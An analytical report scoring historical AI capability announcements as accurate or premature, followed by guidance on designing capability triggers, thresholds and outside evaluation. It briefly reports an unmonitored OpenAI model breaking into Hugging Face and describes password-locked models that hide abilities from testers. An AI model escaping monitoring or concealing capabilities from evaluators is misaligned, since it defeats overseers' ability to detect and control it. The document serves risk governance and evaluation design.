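| AlphaStar | Jan 2019 | Accurate | Matches professionals on human terms | Aug 2019 | −7 months | Premature |
| GPT-4 bar exam | Mar 2023 | Accurate | Beats nine in ten candidates | Not dated | Unknown | Premature |
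| *Sparks of AGI* | Mar 2023 | Late (about 7 months) | GPT-4 is an early AGI | None | None | Unresolvable |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | Accurate | A public model scores 85% | Apr 2025–Jul 2026 | −4 to −19 months | Premature |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Dec 2024 | Accurate | A public model scores 25% in an independent test | Apr–Dec 2025 | −4 to −12 months | Premature |
| GPT-4.5 Turing test | Mar 2025 | Accurate | Nobody can tell machines from people | Not yet | Still growing | Premature |
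| Claude Opus 4 (ASL-3) | May 2025 | Accurate | Helps novices make biological or chemical weapons | None | None | Unresolvable |
| ChatGPT agent | Jul 2025 | Accurate | Helps novices create biological threats | None | None | Unresolvable |
| Olympiad gold | Jul 2025 | Accurate | Solves contest problems like a gold medallist | Jul 2025 | Under 3 months | Accurate |
| Ten Erdős problems | Oct 2025 | Accurate | Solves ten open problems | May 2026 | −7 months | Premature |
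| Astra at Critical | Sep 1, 2026 | Accurate | Meets the full Critical definition | Aug–Sep 2026 | Under 1 month | Accurate |
| "AGI era" | Sep 2026 | Unresolvable | Astra meets OpenAI's charter | Not yet | Still growing | Premature |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes | Sep 2026 | Accurate | Resolves the Millennium Prize problem | Sep 2026 | Under 3 months | Accurate |
| Anthropic's acceleration | Nov 2026 | Accurate | AI has already doubled the pace of progress | None | None | Unresolvable |
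| Riemann hypothesis | Nov 2026 | Accurate | The hypothesis is proved | Nov 2026 | Under 3 months | Accurate |

### Counting the verdicts

| Verdict | Narrow reading | 95% interval | Broad reading | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 28 (88%) | 72–95% | 4 (13%) | 5–28% |
| Premature | 0 | 0–11% | 23 (72%) | 55–84% |
| Late | 3 (9%) | 3–24% | 0 | 0–11% |
| Unresolvable | 1 (3%) | 1–16% | 5 (16%) | 7–32% |

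Across both readings, 32 of the 64 verdicts are "accurate", 23 "premature", three "late" and six "unresolvable". The accurate share of one half is not very informative, because it averages two readings with quite different results.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. If k of n announcements get a verdict, let p = k ÷ n and z = 1.96. Then:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

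Of the 32 verdicts, 23 were premature, so p is 0.72, the centre is 0.70 and the margin is 0.15, which gives an interval of 55 to 84 percent. This is roughly the range of true rates that could easily have produced a count of 23 if the 32 announcements were drawn at random from a much larger number. The simpler textbook formula would give an interval of zero width for a count of 0, even though 32 cases can't prove that something never happens.

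The next table breaks the verdicts down by kind and by period. The broad readings missing from its last columns are unresolvable.

| Group | Announcements | Narrow accurate | Broad accurate | Broad premature | 95% interval for premature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 68–100% |
| Passing for a human | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 44–100% |
| Perception, language, exams and benchmarks | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 70–100% |
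| Mathematics | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 12–77% |
| General intelligence | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6–79% |
| Risk thresholds | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0–49% |
| *Up to 2015* | 11 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 62–98% |
| *2016 to 2023* | 9 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 57–98% |
| *2024 to November 2026* | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 19–68% |

All four accurate broad readings date from July 2025 or later. If accuracy were unrelated to date, the chance of all four falling among the last 12 announcements would be about 1.4 percent. But three of the four are in mathematics, and the only earlier mathematical case is from 1996. The improvement may therefore be due more to a shift toward mathematics than to laboratories announcing results more carefully.

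### Why narrow readings hold up better

In 24 cases the narrow reading was accurate and the broad one was not, and the reverse never happened. If neither reading had an advantage, a split that lopsided would occur about once in eight million tries. The split is not very surprising, though, because the broad reading claims more than the narrow one and can hardly be true when the narrow one is false. The narrow reading is also defined as what the test showed, so it could be premature only if someone had faked or badly miscounted a result. The 28 accurate verdicts therefore mean that these announcers rarely reported false results, but they don't measure how well the announcers chose their words.

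Only two of the broad claims, those about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, are of a kind that a computer can check completely. Both were accurate, while only two of the other 30 were. Two cases picked at random would both be accurate about 1 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence that machine-checkable claims are accurate most often, because these two were not picked at random and their outcomes were already known. A proof checker also doesn't ensure that the code states the theorem in the headline, as some of OpenAI's October 2026 papers showed.

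### Whether the lags have shortened

Of the 23 announcements that were premature when read broadly, 19 have at least a rough date for when AI crossed the threshold. The median announcement was 14 to 20 years early among the nine from before 2016, 10 months to 2½ years early among the seven from 2016 to 2023, and 4 to 12 months early among the three since 2024.

Some of this shortening is an illusion, because a lag can be measured only after a claim comes true, and recent claims have had time to come true only if their lag was short. A fairer comparison is the share of premature claims that came true within two years. Of the ten made before 2016, one did (the claim that Claudico matched top professionals). Of the eight made from 2016 to 2023, at least three did, and as many as seven may have, because four have uncertain crossing dates. If the number is three, a difference this large would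 occur by chance about 21 percent of the time. If it is seven, the figure is about 0.2 percent.

The lags have probably shortened, but it is unclear by how much. The exaggerations have also become smaller, and smaller exaggerations would come true sooner even if progress had never sped up. In January 2016 AlphaGo had to improve from beating a 2-dan professional to beating a 9-dan one, whereas the 1954 translation program had 250 dictionary entries and would have needed to handle the whole scientific literature.

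### Changing the scoring rules

| Change | Narrow accurate | Broad accurate | Broad premature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Allow announcements up to 12 months late | 30–31 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Also allow them up to 12 months early | 30–31 of 32 | 9–12 of 32 | 15–18 of 32 |
| Drop the unresolvable cases | 28 of 31 | 4 of 27 | 23 of 27 |
| Change doubtful verdicts in the announcers' favour | 29 of 32 | 7 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
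| Change doubtful verdicts against them | 24 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Add 12 other announcements | 36 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 28 of 44 |

Widening the window to twelve months doesn't change the results for the broad readings, since none of them was late. On the narrow readings, it moves the Fan Hui match and *Sparks of AGI* from late to accurate, and perhaps also Simon and Newell's announcement, which lagged by about a year.

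Counting announcements that came up to a year early as accurate, as someone planning several years ahead might reasonably do, changes the results most. Even then, premature readings outnumber accurate ones. The "AGI era" announcement could still count as accurate if a machine meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter by September 2027.

Three verdicts on the broad reading could change in the announcers' favour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance, and someone who agrees would call the 1997 claim accurate. The March 2016 verdict on AlphaGo and the finding that Astra falls short of OpenAI's charter were both close judgements. On the narrow reading, the lag for *Sparks of AGI* is based on one person's recollection.

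An old logbook could show that either of the 1950s demonstrations was late. Outsiders could not check o3's FrontierMath score, and Anthropic may have had grounds to expect a doubling months before November. Astra's published results do not quite cover the Critical definition. Anthropic's announcement could also be read broadly, as saying that its AI can do its researchers' jobs. That claim would have been premature, because METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain.

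The last row adds the other announcements scored in earlier sections, such as the solution of checkers and Jensen Huang's two declarations about AGI. Adding them barely changes the proportions, though they include the only announcement that was premature when read narrowly (Huang's, about a billion-dollar company) and the only one that was late when read broadly (AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie).

### What a list of famous cases leaves out

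None of these tests fixes the main weakness of the count, which is that the 32 cases are on the list because people remember them. Suppose that 30 of every 100 announcements are premature, and that half of the premature ones become famous, perhaps because critics keep retelling them, but only a tenth of the others do. A list of famous cases would then contain 15 premature announcements and 7 others, making it 68 percent premature, more than double the true rate. A confidence interval cannot correct for this, because it accounts only for chance variation in sampling. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, since a false claim withdrawn within a week may be forgotten.

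The cases are not independent either. OpenAI made or shared nine of the last 14 announcements, so its habits strongly affect the recent figures. Collections of forecasts have the same problem. Muehlhauser (2016) found in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that about 70 percent of a well-known collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

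A better sample would be selected by a rule. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. Its protocol fixed in advance which sources to search and which wording counted as a claim, and the list of 17 claims was final before anyone computed a verdict. A later check found that one of the 17 quotations did not appear in its source, which left 16 sources. According to the paper, even these proportions do not estimate how common unsupported claims are in the field. That caution applies even more to the 32 cases, which were picked by people who knew how each one turned out.

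The table includes only thresholds that somebody announced. Three of the 64 verdicts are "late", but few people announce something that has been true for years. The table can therefore show how often announcements were early, but not how often machines crossed a threshold unnoticed.

Many crossings may well have gone unnoticed at the time, because no one can tell that a machine has passed people on a test unless people have taken it too. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and 52 gave no human baseline. Only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for the people it tested.

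Researchers also tend to test old models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 12,668 papers and found that the median paper tested a system well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart, and it was widening. Readers of these papers would learn about many crossings late. The lag also affects the verdicts above, since a crossing date is the date of the first good evidence. If the evidence arrives a year after the ability does, a true announcement made in between will count as premature.

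Running the same test on successive models catches more of these threshold crossings. Adamczewski and Bloom could call Astra's ability to solve open Erdős problems new because the four other models they tested solved none.

### Earlier tallies

Most earlier tallies ask whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim came too early, so their results are only loosely comparable with these. The closest parallel to the narrow and broad readings comes from mathematics. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running a Google DeepMind system on all 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. An automatic check left 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could give a definite mark to 200 of them:

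| Result | Number | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Of those, answered the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

The other 50 correct answers solved the problem as written but missed its point, often in a trivial way. The gap between 63 and 13 resembles the gap between narrow and broad readings, but the narrow success rate here is 31.5 percent, against 88 percent for the famous announcements. The most likely explanation is that Feng and colleagues counted every answer the system produced, including those nobody would have announced. Laboratories usually discard their failures before announcing results, which makes announcements look far more reliable than the systems behind them.

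Their count of apparently new solutions also fell from nine to five before publication, because experts kept finding earlier work, and has since fallen to four. Someone who announced the results on the first day would have reported more than twice the true number.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) had the most complete sample, covering all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between March 1 and August 20, 2026. A language model extracted what the papers said about AI. In 1,712 papers, AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution. Those papers mentioned named open problems 717 times and described the problem as fully resolved in 510 cases (71 percent). Nobody checked the proofs, so the 71 percent measures how often mathematicians claim success and can't be compared with the verdicts here. Scoring a random sample of those 510 claims by the same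 seven steps would test mathematical announcements much better than scoring five famous ones.

A community register tracks AI work on Erdős problems. By the time of an article in Scientific American, AI had helped move about 100 problems into its "solved" column, mostly by finding old papers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that the register is selective, mixes full solutions with partial and incorrect ones, and does not record how many problems people tried. The register therefore gives no success rate.

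For claims of a "state of the art" result, Oh checked up to 190 pairs of leading models on each benchmark. More than half of the pairs failed at least one test of superiority, even when Oh relaxed any one threshold. On the benchmark that Oh studied most closely, the problem was worst among the top ten models, which are the ones that get announced. This sample avoids the bias towards famous claims because it includes every pair, whether or not anyone boasted about it. Like the broad readings, Oh's results show that the scores are usually real but the models often aren't superior.

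Reviews of research papers have found similar problems. One review, quoted in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), found that advances in machine learning often "evaporate under closer scrutiny", and the BMJ review of medical imaging judged most of its 81 studies to be at high risk of bias. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi and colleagues found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but added that the tests were too faulty to show that people were still better. By that standard, the broad reading of the SQuAD announcement would be unresolvable rather than premature.

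Forecasts seem to come true more often than broad readings of announcements. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48 percent, compared with 13 percent for broad readings. But the grading was not independent, and each prediction had a year to come true. If announcements also get a year, between 28 and 38 percent of the broad readings hold up. The remaining difference may come from the wording, because the report's predictions are meant to be falsifiable, while the broad reading of an announcement often isn't written down until a critic or scorer needs it.

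## How to build a warning signal and a trigger that the record supports

A trigger is a rule that requires a stated action once AI crosses a stated threshold. Its designers can write down the criterion before anyone knows the result, which few announcers since 1954 have done. Designing a trigger takes six steps: naming the harm, choosing a measure, setting the threshold, confirming the signal, specifying the action, and planning how to revise the rule and stand down.

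A trigger can fail by firing when no model has crossed the threshold (a false alarm) or by not firing when one has (a miss). Most famous headlines announced capabilities that the machines did not yet have, so a trigger based on headlines would have produced false alarms for decades. Developers' findings about their own models tend to come late or with much of the evidence missing, so a trigger that required a confirmed finding would risk misses.

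### Name the harm

The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had no test for AGI, so an expert panel would have had to rule without one. Narrower terms can have the same problem. OpenAI's High level for biology refers to "meaningful" help for novices but has no test for what counts as meaningful, so even a randomised trial of novices could not show whether a model had reached that level.

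A usable statement of the harm includes who does the damage, what they do with the AI's help, how bad the result is and what they could have done without it. For example, a regulator worried about cyberattacks on hospitals could write, "Someone with no hacking experience uses an AI agent to shut down a well-defended hospital network, which they could not do with ordinary tools." Unlike "dangerous cyber capabilities", this is specific enough for a security expert to build a test around. The steps below use this invented hospital rule as their example.

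### Choose a measure

| Measure | How early it is available | How reliable it is | How easy it is to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | A crude guide to ability that gets worse every year | Fairly easy |
| Benchmark scores | Soon after training | Good in the middle of the range, poor near the ceiling | Easy |
| Human uplift trials | Months after training | Closest to the harm, but imprecise when small | Hard if the plan is public beforehand |
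| Research acceleration | After several models | Estimates differ by a factor of nearly three | Fairly easy |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Convincing when they happen, but their absence proves little | Easy, by not looking |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers must plan it in advance, so it gives the earliest signal, and two laws use it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can add models below this threshold to the category, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act,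 passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Developers whose models exceed it must publish information about each new model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

The same number of training operations produces a more capable model every year. If training methods become three times as efficient annually, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. It would fall below California's threshold within the first year and below Europe's within the third. Developers can also improve a model's results with more computing during use, as OpenAI did with o3 on ARC-AGI-1, and neither law counts this computing. But a crude measure is good enough for both laws, because they use it to decide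 which developers have to test and report, not which models are dangerous.

Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but only over part of their range. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, in 2020, and that GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent by 2023. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent without cheating. A rule that required action at 95 percent would never have triggered. A trigger should therefore sit in the middle of a test's range, with a harder test ready before the first one saturates.

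A human uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. It comes closest to measuring the harm, but it is slow, and results from the trial of mid-2025 models appeared only in 2026. Asking people how much AI helps them is much faster but much less reliable. A forum comment by wunan, in *wunan's Shortform*, discusses an Anthropic system card in which the median heavy user reported that AI doubled their output. Wunan suspects that the figure is inflated, because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

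Estimates of research acceleration depend heavily on which models are compared. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from roughly 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gave two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the trigger were set at 2, the choice of which models to include could determine whether the company has to act.

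Incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss, but people find them only where they look. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Designers should count near misses during testing as incidents, since these come before anyone outside has suffered much harm. They should also require monitoring before they treat a period without reported incidents as reassuring.

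No single measure is early, reliable and hard to game, but evaluators can use the early, crude ones to choose which models get the slow, accurate tests. For the hospital rule, they could choose models by compute. The main measure could be the hardest break-in an agent completes on a practice network, expressed as the hours an expert would need. The test should allow many attempts, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to get in only once.

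### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In the November 2026 OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity becomes available later than compute but earlier than most benchmark scores. The post included OpenAI's own figures.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4, the same as if the model had given four tokens an equal chance at each step. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The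 logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and pretraining, the first stage of training, aims to reduce it.

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made this part of a broader plan. Laboratories would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that the safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The plan therefore provides a measure but leaves most of the other steps undone.

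Perplexity has continued to track progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Its main weakness is that it captures only gains from pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is about 16 months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI has measured for leading models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have detected little of the progress in those years, although GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons.

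Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but o3 is good evidence for his first objection.

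Perplexity can be very easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once but might miss a subtler version, such as an odd choice of training data. Perplexity per token also depends on how a company divides text into tokens, though measuring it on a shared set of texts and adjusting for length would mostly solve that problem.

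Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate of what a limit on perplexity would achieve. The study used a linear fit to predict the capability scores of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behave similarly, the limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

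Halving the pace would still double the time available to respond to other warnings. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal for a similar reason, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. In a trigger, perplexity is most useful as an early sign that a more capable model is coming, used alongside direct tests of what the finished model can do.

### How sure to be before acting

Acting on every hint would be very expensive, and waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting when there has been no crossing costs F, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F. Waiting when there has been one costs M, so the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Acting is better when

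p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the rule is to act at any probability above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent.

M includes only the harm that acting would prevent. If the safeguards would stop half the attacks on hospitals, M falls to 4.5 and the probability needed to justify them rises to 18 percent. Less costly measures are justified at much lower probabilities. Extra testing that costs 0.1 and prevents a third of the harm is worthwhile above 0.1 ÷ 3.1, or about 3 percent. A rule with several steps, from more testing to restricted access to a halt in training, therefore makes better use of weak evidence than one with a single drastic response.

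The formula also shows why a developer should not set the level on its own. False alarms lose it sales and delay its models, while a miss mostly harms other people. If the developer bore only a ninth of the harm in the hospital example, F and M would both be 1 for the developer, and it would wait until a crossing was more likely than not.

Nobody knows F and M exactly, but writing down rough figures focuses the debate on the right things. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it covers, which gives one input for F. Developers should also publish a probability, because "cannot rule out" could mean 2 percent or 60 percent, and those call for different responses. Anthropic's public phrase "less than a factor of 2" was similarly uninformative.

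### How early to act

Hospitals need time to fix their networks, and developers need time to build safeguards. During that time the models keep improving. If a measure doubles every T months and the response takes L months, the trigger has to sit at

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/T)

If capability doubles every four months and a response takes six months, the trigger should be set at 2^(−1.5), or about 35 percent, of the dangerous level. For example, if agents that can complete a 40-hour break-in would endanger hospitals, the rule should take effect when agents can complete a 14-hour break-in.

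The right trigger level depends heavily on the pace of progress. METR tracks the length of software task, in human working time, that models complete half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, but its 2026 revision puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. A designer who relied on the old pace would have set the hospital trigger at 22 hours. At the new pace, models would go from 22 hours to 40 in about three months, half the time the response takes.

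Measured progress has sped up before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. Specialists did not foresee the latest change. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. A trigger should therefore specify how often to remeasure the pace, and its level should move automatically when the pace changes.

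L has to include every delay, but rules tend to count only the last one, the response time. If a developer tests a new model every four months, takes two months to confirm a signal and takes another six to respond, L is twelve months. With a doubling time of four months, that is three doublings, so the trigger belongs at an eighth of the dangerous level, or five hours in the hospital example.

The formula works only for measures that grow by doubling. Epoch AI's index has risen by a roughly steady number of points a year, so the designer should instead subtract the expected gain from the dangerous score. At 16.6 points a year, six months of growth puts the trigger about eight points below that score. Neither method works for a percentage score on one benchmark, where a single point can mean very little or a great deal. The problem with perplexity is that nobody has established which value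 corresponds to danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

The cost rule should therefore use the probability that a model will cross the threshold before the response is ready, rather than the probability that one already has. Anthropic's threshold for faster research rightly covers expected as well as observed acceleration, but the company withheld the forecasts.

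### Confirm the signal

Suppose that one new model in ten has crossed a threshold. Two tests each catch 90 percent of the crossings and raise a false alarm for 20 percent of the other models. The table shows the results for 1,000 models.

| Models | Crossed | Not crossed | Share that have crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| First test raises an alarm | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Both raise an alarm, independent errors | 81 | 36 | 69% |
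| First raises an alarm, second doesn't, independent errors | 9 | 144 | 6% |
| Both raise an alarm, shared flaw | 81 | 108 | 43% |

Two thirds of first alarms are false, even though the test is fairly good, because models that haven't crossed the threshold are much more common than models that have. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act whenever the chance of a crossing is above 10 percent, and after one alarm it is 33 percent. The developer can then carry on if a second test raises the chance to 69 percent, or stand down if it lowers the chance to 6 percent. OpenAI followed this order with Astra, restricting work on the model first and completing better tests afterwards. Waiting for confirmation makes sense for drastic actions, because if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the chance must be above 50 percent and one alarm is not enough.

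The last row assumes that the second test repeats 60 percent of the first test's false alarms, which is likely if both have the same weakness. For example, a model that remembers the answers can score well on two programming tests that were both built from public code. If the second test repeated all of the first test's alarms, both false and correct, the probability would stay at 33 percent however many such tests the developer ran.

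Shared flaws also cause misses. If each test misses ten crossings in 100 and either alarm is enough to start the response, two independent tests miss only one, but two tests that miss the same crossings still miss ten. ARC Prize's standard harness underestimated Astra's ability on ARC-AGI-3, and a second test in the same harness would probably have done the same. Independent confirmation therefore needs different tasks, software and preferably people. The hospital rule could combine the practice network with a team of security experts who attack real hospital software with its owners' permission.

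A developer also needs evidence for the 90 and 20 percent figures. Otherwise it won't know how often its tests miss an ability. Testers can run a new test on older models whose abilities are now well known. They can also train a capable model to hide an ability unless it sees a password, then check whether colleagues who don't know the password can uncover the ability.

### Fix the action

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, set out the standard form for such a rule in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model gains a certain ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay deployment or development. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on the rule, because it imposes little burden until the condition is met. It also gives developers a reason to build the protections early.

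The "if" half is often called a tripwire, and crossing it obliges people to act. A canary is an early sign that something bigger is coming, and it prompts people to look harder. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, suggests asking experts to map which abilities depend on which others, then watching for the ones that would make many more possible.

The record gives reasons to be wary of canaries, or early warning signs. Many people once took master-level chess for a sign of general intelligence, but Deep Blue reached that level with methods that came nowhere near it. An impressive feat is a poor canary if a machine can achieve it without the ability that matters. A dangerous ability may also appear without the expected sign, which is worse. Cremer and Whittlestone's method reduces the first problem by asking experts to map causes instead of choosing feats,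 but the map is still only as good as the experts' understanding. The appearance of a canary is therefore a good reason to test more often, but people shouldn't relax just because one hasn't appeared.

Tripwires are precise, so a developer can avoid them by testing poorly, testing late or stopping just short of the threshold. A rule can counter this by setting a date for each test and treating a missing result as a crossed threshold. Anthropic once counted a missing survey answer as evidence that its model could not automate research, which is the wrong default.

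The action needs a named person, a deadline and a test of whether it worked. Anthropic declared its 2025 threshold on time, but a gap in its misuse filters later went unnoticed for eleven months. OpenAI had monitoring but was not running it on the model that escaped. The hospital rule could require the developer to restrict the agent's hacking tools within a day, warn hospitals' security teams within a week, and pay outside experts to attack the restrictions every month.

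### Whether general intelligence will have a fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will persuade everyone at once that the time has come to act. The essay draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm matters less as evidence of a fire than as public permission to leave without looking foolish. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs, but that there would always be respectable people saying they meant nothing.

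Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that groups often respond to a danger as the evidence builds up, without any single event making it acceptable to act. If so, the lack of an alarm for general intelligence matters less than Yudkowsky thought, and better evidence and arguments can partly substitute for one.

Much of the record supports Yudkowsky on general intelligence. When Huang and Brockman said that general intelligence had arrived or its era had begun, people argued about the term, and long-term interest rates hardly moved. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings about Anthropic surprised so many people, since the laboratories had been saying for some time that their private information was alarming.

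But people can agree in advance on what a narrower signal means. A bell means "leave the building" only because everyone has learned that it does, and an if-then commitment can do the same for a specific danger. OpenAI's August 2026 notice about Astra worked somewhat like an alarm, because the company's framework already attached consequences to the Critical level. Anthropic's filings for its share sale were a poor alarm. In the November 2 version, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. In the November 10 version, it said that it had met the threshold, but Zinner, who compared the filings, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. A trigger should therefore specify who must receive the signal and how quickly.

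### Who decides, and who sees the evidence

Developers can judge their own models quickly and know them better than anyone else, but they are harmed by false alarms and not by most misses. An outside evaluator has better incentives but less information. A good compromise is to let either one raise the alarm and require both to agree before it ends. This leads to more false alarms and fewer misses, which is appropriate when a miss does more harm.

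Outside review doesn't need many people, but it takes time. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Something that doubles every four months grows by more than half in eleven weeks, so a trigger cannot depend on evaluators who start work only after the warning signal.

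Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way round this. The company plans to permanently host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Pachocki wants the law to go further in one respect, with regulators requiring laboratories to publish their progress towards AI that improves itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

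Full publication would be a mistake when the evidence could help attackers or help rivals speed up. But the decision-makers should see everything, including forecasts, and the public should get the probability, the reasons and a list of what is missing. METR negotiated part of this for its study of Anthropic. It had the right to say that the company had removed material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Access doesn't guarantee agreement, though. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

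### Revising the rule and standing down

Thresholds often fit badly two or three years after they are written. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. It had good reason to, since the framework no longer suited the models the company was building, but the announcement came awkwardly soon after Astra had come close to the framework's highest level. Anthropic's current wording of its acceleration threshold took effect a week before the cut-off date for the models the company was about to assess.

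Banning revision would lock in bad tests, so the rule should make convenient revisions difficult instead:

- The version in force when a model's training begins applies to that model for good.
- A change that makes the rule stricter takes effect immediately, and one that loosens it takes effect after six months.
- For a year after any change, the developer publishes its verdict under both the old and the new wording.
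- Someone outside the company has to agree that a looser version still covers the original harm.

Publishing both verdicts is probably the most useful of these, because it would reveal at once whether new wording had changed the answer.

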